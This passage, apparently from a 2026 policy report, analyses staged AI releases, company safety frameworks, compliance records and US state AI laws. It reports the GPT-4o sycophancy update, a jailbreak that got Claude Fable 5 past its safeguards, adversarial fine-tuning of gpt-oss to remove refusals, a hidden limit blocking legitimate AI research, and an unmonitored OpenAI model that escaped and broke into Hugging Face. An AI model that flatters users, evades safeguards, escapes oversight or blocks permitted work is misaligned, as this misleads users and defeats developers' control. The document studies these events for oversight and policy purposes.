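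Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) illustrates what the checks protect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux and built working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla soon began fixing them, but an attacker with the same access could have kept them secret.

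An identity check establishes who someone is, which helps after abuse has happened but does not rule it out. A verified employee can turn dishonest, and a thief can take over a verified account. Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval, which is why there are limits on customers whose use OpenAI cannot see.

Restricted access may also favour companies that are already powerful. The launch partners Anthropic named for Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. The only non-profit among the outside partners named is the Linux Foundation. The companies on the list could secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy, and they learned months before others what such models can do.

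Anthropic can reply that it chose partners by how many people their software affects. It estimates that a major attack on most of the organisations added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Fixing Linux or a widely used browser also protects people who have never heard of the programme. More than 40 other organisations had access from the start, and the June additions extended access to power, water and healthcare. OpenAI replies that a developer should use objective criteria and automated checks that both small and large applicants can pass, rather than decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

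OpenAI's approach answers more of the objection, because a small security firm can apply without knowing anyone at the company. Anthropic now also lets organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Even so, a firm with a legal department and a long record will find it easier to prove its trustworthiness than a freelance researcher will, and a company outside the United States depends on American policy as well as on the developer. Developers could show how serious the remaining bias is by publishing the numbers of applicants and acceptances by size and country.

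### How much use it takes to notice a failure

A developer can offer a new model to a small share of its ordinary users, ideally chosen at random, while everyone else keeps the old one. This is the first stage with enough varied, everyday use to reveal uncommon faults.

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of exchanges (each a request and its answer), and the developer notices each failure with probability *d*. After *N* independent exchanges, the chance that the developer has noticed at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ᴺ.

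If a failure happens once in 100,000 exchanges and the developer notices every case, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing it. After 300,000 exchanges, the chance is about 95%, by the rule of three. A busier service reaches that number sooner.

| Service | Exchanges per day | Time to a 95% chance if the developer notices every failure | Time if it notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
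| Small service, all users | 5,000 | 60 days | 600 days |
| Large service, 1% of users | 100,000 | 3 days | 30 days |
| Large service, all users | 10,000,000 | 43 minutes | About 7 hours |

A large developer can learn more from three days with 1% of its users than a small one can from a month with all of its own. A 1% rollout of the small service would need more than 16 years, so a small developer cannot rely on this stage to reveal rare failures.

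In all three cases, users experience the same number of failures by the time the developer has a 95% chance of noticing one. That number is about three if the developer notices every failure and about 30 if it notices one in ten. A slower release does not reduce it, but better detection does, for example through a visible button for reporting problems and staff who read the reports.

A small rollout limits the harm done between noticing a failure and stopping it. Suppose the developer needs three days to understand the problem and withdraw the model. In that time, another 300 failures will occur if all users of the large service are on the new model, but only about three if 1% of users are.

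The formula treats exchanges as independent and users as alike, which does not hold for some failures. Attackers may wait until a model reaches everyone, and dependence on a chatbot can develop over months without any single answer looking wrong. A single observed failure may also look like a fluke. The times in the table are therefore closer to minimums than to safe rollout lengths.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

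OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the best-documented failure of this stage, an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much too eager to please. The fault was common, but OpenAI's measurements were poorly suited to detect it.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

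The update then went through the usual checks. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small number of users got the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the automated and A/B test results over the expert testers' impressions.

The A/B test could hardly have revealed the fault, because OpenAI measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings that had probably helped to cause it. An answer that flattered someone into a bad decision could count as a good result. In the formula, *d* was close to zero, and if *d* is zero, no amount of use will reveal a failure. So although the test had enough users to expose a common fault, OpenAI had no measurement that would detect one.

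People quickly noticed problems once the update was public. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users excessively, praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company was sure something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

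OpenAI could recover reasonably quickly because it still had a working older version to return to. But the rollout was too fast. The update reached everyone in two days, and the company needed two more to be sure of the problem. Limiting the update to a few per cent of users over the weekend might have spared most people, though fewer users would also have made fewer complaints to draw attention to the problem.

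OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers can describe what bothers them, which thumbs-up ratings can't capture. But they are likely to be enthusiasts and may not resemble the people an over-agreeable model would hurt most.

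### Everyone at once

General release brings in people who want to misuse the model, and the developer has to look for them. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for customers involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons work or copying its models. An investigation after the fact can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time cannot do.

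An export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, three days after its release. The order followed a report of a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way to get past the model's safeguards and have it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating an attack.

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had unlocked anything that other models couldn't do. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as a precaution. Without the government's reasons, it is hard to judge whether officials saw the same evidence and interpreted it differently.

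The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

Anthropic had to cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check immediately who was a foreign national. A developer can withdraw a model from the customers who pose a risk and keep serving the rest only if it has already set up a way to separate them, such as by country, verified identity or the tools they use.

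The episode also showed that there is no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. A shared scale would help most if developers and the government agreed beforehand which scores should lead to a new filter and which to a suspension.

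Users can report problems with a safeguard only if they can see it. Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden limit on its use for AI research and reversed the policy a day later. A user who runs into a hidden limit may conclude that the model is bad at the task, and the developer will not hear that the limit is blocking legitimate work. Anthropic now tells users when Fable 5's new cyber classifier blocks a request.

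### Open weights need a different test

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer notice and correct failures in any of these ways. Users can also remove the safeguards, so a test of the model as published is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with it. Before release, the developer has to try its best to retrain the model to cause harm, as that person would, and measure the result.

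OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, which it published in August 2025 as its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed a skilled attacker with a large computing budget. OpenAI's researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

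The retrained model performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it was not substantially more capable than they were. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish.

The test measured the right thing, and its result supported the release in those two areas. But a half-hearted attack would also have produced a low score, so the result is reassuring only to the extent that the researchers tried hard. They had every advantage an attacker might want, including OpenAI's own training methods. However, attackers have unlimited time, and better methods of retraining will work on the same weights years later. A developer should therefore want a retrained model to fall well short of a dangerous threshold, rather than just below it.

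Comparing a model with others that people can already download is also useful, because withholding it prevents little if an equally capable one is available. But this comparison alone can justify a long series of small increases. If ten successive releases each raise some measure of publicly available dangerous ability by 5%, the total increase is 63%, yet every developer can truthfully call its own contribution marginal. Comparing each model with the High threshold guards against this, because the threshold does not change when someone else publishes a model.

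A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still use the earlier stages by first offering the model from its own servers. A few weeks of ordinary use may reveal faults like GPT-4o's flattery while the developer can still correct them for everyone. This use will not reveal what the model can do after someone retrains it for harmful purposes, because customers who use it through a server cannot freely change its weights.

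## What companies promise in public, and whether they keep to it

Developers make most release decisions themselves. A safety framework is meant to let outsiders compare those decisions with the company's earlier promises. This works only if the promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice when the company breaks one. In the frameworks in force in 2026, most of the specific promises are about procedure and publication. Promises to hold a model back depend much more on the company's own judgement, and some are weaker than they were in 2023.

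### The parts of a framework

According to METR, published frameworks have several parts in common, including conditions for halting development, rules on when and how thoroughly to test, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the document. The details differ considerably between companies, including which risks they cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four capability thresholds. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that automates research. None covers hacking, which helps explain why the policy did not require Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

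OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for hacking but none for deception or sabotage by the model. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model only after the model reaches the High or Critical level in an ability the company tracks. Google DeepMind has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The same model could therefore cross a threshold at one company and none at another.

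| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, as assessed by the Future of Life Institute (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Now include manipulation and misalignment |
| At a threshold | The company's own plans, next to stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Thresholds need to be more measurable |
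| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Unclear who could halt a release independently of the executives |
| Outside review | Compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | "When available and feasible" | Needs an independent audit |
| Changes | The board approves them, and the company publishes a changelog | The company publishes a change log | Has weakened its pause commitments |

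Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. It can therefore drop a commitment without giving people who relied on it time to object. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

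### Firm verbs and soft standards

The verbs a company uses help show how firm a promise is. Anthropic says it "will" publish a risk report every three to six months, which outsiders can check. It is more cautious about results. It "expect[s]" to keep meeting its recommended standard for known weapons but "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who keep adapting. It "will work toward a practice" of outside review, which commits it only to trying. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments".

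OpenAI words its promise about release more firmly, saying it "won't deploy" models above its thresholds until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But its leadership decides what is sufficient, and its framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

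A company can also do more than its framework requires. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, although the company's 2025 framework had not promised assessments this extensive.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry protect such a model well enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak it reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It thinks this would probably take security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research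 organisation RAND. Anthropic is in effect admitting that it may run a model with less protection than it thinks the world needs. This candour is useful, but nobody can hold the company to the stricter standards it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a promise that outsiders can check. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if it saw or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly caused in large part by AI doing the research. Doubling here means two years of progress in one, which is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. If better hardware and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would give an 81-fold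 gain (9²).

Anthropic clarified this definition in April and changed it again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors cancel out the gain. The exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and anyone assessing whether the company has crossed it must first check which version was in force.

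### System cards and risk reports

A system card covers one model at the time of its release. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. It also committed to explaining why it released the model and, for models above High, what safeguards it added. Readers get this information only after the decision is final, and they may get none about a model the company never releases.

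Anthropic introduced risk reports in February 2026, partly to fill these gaps. They cover all its public models, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. If the company finds between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

A system card mostly describes what a model did in tests. In a risk report, Anthropic has to estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It also has to review its record since the last report, including changes to the safeguards it described, decisions to deploy models internally and missed goals on its roadmap. This review makes risk reports more useful than system cards for checking whether the company keeps its promises.

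Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the company has removed so much text that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Reviewers receive nearly the whole text. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise anything as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

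Employees provide another check, because they can compare the public version with what they know. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full report. Anthropic now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It said that as the company grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. That is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission.

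### What the documents commit companies to

The most detailed comparison of frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that work. For each company, they published a score on every criterion, with their reasoning, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

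Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These percentages are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with some that have had decades of practice. Their "peer ceiling" avoids this problem by combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. It comes to 54%, three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, so companies could close much of that gap fairly quickly. However, no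 company has yet adopted all these practices at once, so the ceiling does not show that doing so is practical.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written. They acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its framework, that scoring took subjective judgement, and that they scored the presence of a commitment rather than its quality. A company could therefore raise its score by copying a competitor's paragraph. They scored the companies before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% applies to a document no longer in force.

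The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. This is largely because companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when they discuss costly actions such as a pause.

### Grades for practice

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included published test results, system cards, whistleblowing policies and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale that runs to 4.3.

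| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

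The institute campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and some of its indicators reflect that. One is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised to call for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Someone who thinks the statement was misguided would not mark a company down for refusing to sign it.

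The grades are also judgements, and reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger than the usual disagreement between two reviewers. The gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral is much harder to attribute to chance.

Some of that larger gap may still be due to companies disclosing less. Five companies answered the survey and four did not, including all three that received failing grades. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little would score poorly on this index. This is fair if the aim is to grade what the public can verify, but it makes the index a poor guide to how safe such a company's models are.

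The institute and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, but their scores are not comparable. In their criticisms, both call for companies to set measurable thresholds, undergo independent audits and state clearly who can stop a release. The institute also advises OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

### The record of compliance

The longest-running promises are those that companies made to the White House from July 2023 onwards, on matters such as testing before release and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public conduct of all 16 companies that eventually signed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But companies have good reason to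 keep security measures private, so a zero there means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise.

The promise to publish a safety framework, which companies made in Seoul in 2024, is easier to check. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or from Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Both were more than a year past the deadline, and neither faced a formal penalty.

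Several system cards have come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, describing that first version as experimental, and published its model card (Google's term for a system card) three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card about six weeks later. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told the news site TechCrunch that there would be no separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI's promise to publish findings with "each frontier model release" allows this, because the company decides which models count as frontier models. A developer could remove that discretion by promising a card, even a short one, for every model it offers to customers.

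In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four lapses, which it lists on the page where it logs policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which could be read as requiring an update. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

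Anthropic could report that it was three days late with its testing only because it had set a deadline. It then doubled the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. Both changes may have been improvements, but complying with a rule is less impressive when the company relaxed it after breaking it. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside organisation to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

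OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, its most dangerous category, but it apparently did not do so. On 18 August 2026 it announced plans to revise the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing thresholds, and it released the model two days later. On 28 September it was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI did not strictly break a promise, since it had said only that it expected to update the framework, but it reached Critical with rules it already considered out of date.

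### The pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, matched levels of ability with sets of required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place in time. In version 2.0, from 2024, Anthropic kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It withdrew the unilateral pledge in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

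Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models above its automated-research threshold. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless or secretive competitor, when the pressure to continue is likely to be greatest.

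In that case, the policy requires disclosure and approval instead. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others would create much of the risk anyway, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report. When it makes this argument in an industry it considers highly dangerous, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause. Since April, it has stated more clearly that it can pause whenever it sees fit.

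Anthropic defends the change by arguing that total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's argument is sound if a developer's decision to stop would lead to more extra risk from others than the developer would have added by continuing. If it would lead to less, stopping reduces total risk. Nobody has measured either risk. The argument weakens as a developer's own models become more dangerous, unless the extra risk from others grows as well. The length of the pause also matters. Competitors could gain little during a month spent repairing a safeguard, but a year might change which company leads.

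In 2026, Anthropic kept models of the Mythos class from the general public for nine weeks, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Both companies were still among the leaders afterwards. From this limited evidence, short delays seem possible without falling behind, at least for companies already in a strong position. These cases are little guide to the effects of a long halt in training, which was Anthropic's main worry. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional pledge for short pauses and made only longer ones depend on what its competitors did.

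Critics reply that a promise a company abandons under pressure never constrained it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, though he still expects the new policy to have some influence on what the company does. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's retreat from pause commitments a "moving goalpost" that had damaged frameworks generally, and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse its change.

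The timing gives critics some support, because Anthropic changed its rules as its models were approaching one of the thresholds. On 10 February it reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the next research threshold, though it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. It published the rewrite two weeks later. This does not prove that the company was avoiding an imminent obligation, since crossing the threshold would have required it to make a case about misalignment risk, not necessarily to pause.

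The pledge appears to have influenced ordinary decisions, so "never a constraint" goes too far. If it had had no force, Anthropic would have had little reason to withdraw it before it applied. The company also credits earlier versions of the policy with pushing teams to build safeguards they might otherwise have put off, and it still maintains the protections it developed under them. But the pledge appears to have failed as insurance against the extreme case, and people who joined or supported the company because of that insurance have a fair complaint.

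Companies other than Anthropic have also weakened their promises. OpenAI had added its exception for competitors in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the revision. The revision also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, although OpenAI had listed persuasion as one of the framework's main categories two months earlier, in a report on its Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause even if others did not. These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, because that promise has no exception for what competitors do.

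The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a slowdown or pause, but only if other leading developers stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The companies had not defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would judge. If each waits for all the others, one developer's refusal to stop is enough to keep them all going. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if independent bodies decided which developers had to argue that their models were safe, and whether those arguments were good enough.

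### Whether frameworks change decisions

Companies credit their frameworks with some added safeguards. OpenAI cites June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it expanded testing, consulted outside experts and tightened security. Anthropic's policy had the less direct effect of opening its reasoning to outside criticism. The company could not confidently rule out that its newest models had reached the research threshold, so it had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly stronger model. In February 2026 it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found weaknesses in it.

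Astra is the strongest case of a threshold finding leading directly to a costly safeguard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist misuse better. On a set of jailbreak tests involving hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

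OpenAI also accepted a less convenient product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, users might have to review an action before the model continued, and in other companies' software the task would stop. This suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than look careful, since it could have chosen measures its customers would not notice.

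The pauses in training are harder to attribute to the framework. OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had first announced a pause in some work after assessing Astra's hacking ability. Both reasons probably contributed. Many companies would stop to repair their systems after one of their models broke into another company, even without a framework.

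It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, while it was still defining and introducing new security requirements, OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but continued others that met its strictest existing requirements. It did not formally rate the model Critical until 1 September, when it also declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so the obligation to halt, read literally, may never have applied. A company can avoid this ambiguity by treating a preliminary finding as binding until it has evidence against it.

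Fortune (2026) reported in July that some AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might mean OpenAI had already passed its own limit, because its framework's definition of Critical includes planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets. OpenAI later said Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, was the first model it had rated Critical. The framework gives outsiders no way to contest such a rating.

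The break-in also exposed a gap between the framework and daily practice. The framework covers important agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. But OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, as Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the safeguards then on its public products, which it had not applied to this model, would have prevented the incident.

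Carrying out a framework also takes staff with the time and authority to do it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI describes the duties of its Safety Advisory Group in its framework but does not promise a specific number of people to run the tests. Publishing that number each year would make unannounced cuts much easier to notice.

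## What the law requires of large and small developers

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. New York, Illinois, the European Union, South Korea and China have rules of their own. Most of these laws put their heaviest duties on the biggest developers, measured by computing power, revenue or both, and leave a 40-person company with few duties or none. China's rules depend on whether the public can use the service, so a start-up there has to pass the same tests as a large company.

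### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning they do. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, ten thousand such chips would take about nine and a half months to reach the threshold and cost roughly $140 million. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

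All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a danger.

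A large developer must also publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

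The law prescribes no test or pass mark, so a large developer chooses its own thresholds and is then bound by them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer faces no civil penalty for neglecting its duties, although an employee can still sue it for retaliation.

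According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators had planned a stricter law but changed it to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this may require more legislation.

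### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version signed in December 2025 defined covered developers by the cost of their computing power. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), lawmakers had agreed to replace this with the $500 million revenue test. The March 2026 amendments brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, so New York can add detail without passing another statute.

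New York's legislature originally approved mandatory audits too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that this requirement was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry.

Illinois's act, signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, considers the three states' rules a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three.

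The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents, so someone outside the company could check whether the redactions hide anything important. But the audit assesses whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass by following it.

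California has not added audits to SB 53, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may carry out AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may do the audits these laws cover. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

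Congress could override much of this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in September that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and displace state AI laws. SB 53 already does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### An incident California did not have to hear about

The state reporting rules had an early test when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

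*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why developers may not have to report a security incident. The three states define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this last condition was the hardest to satisfy.

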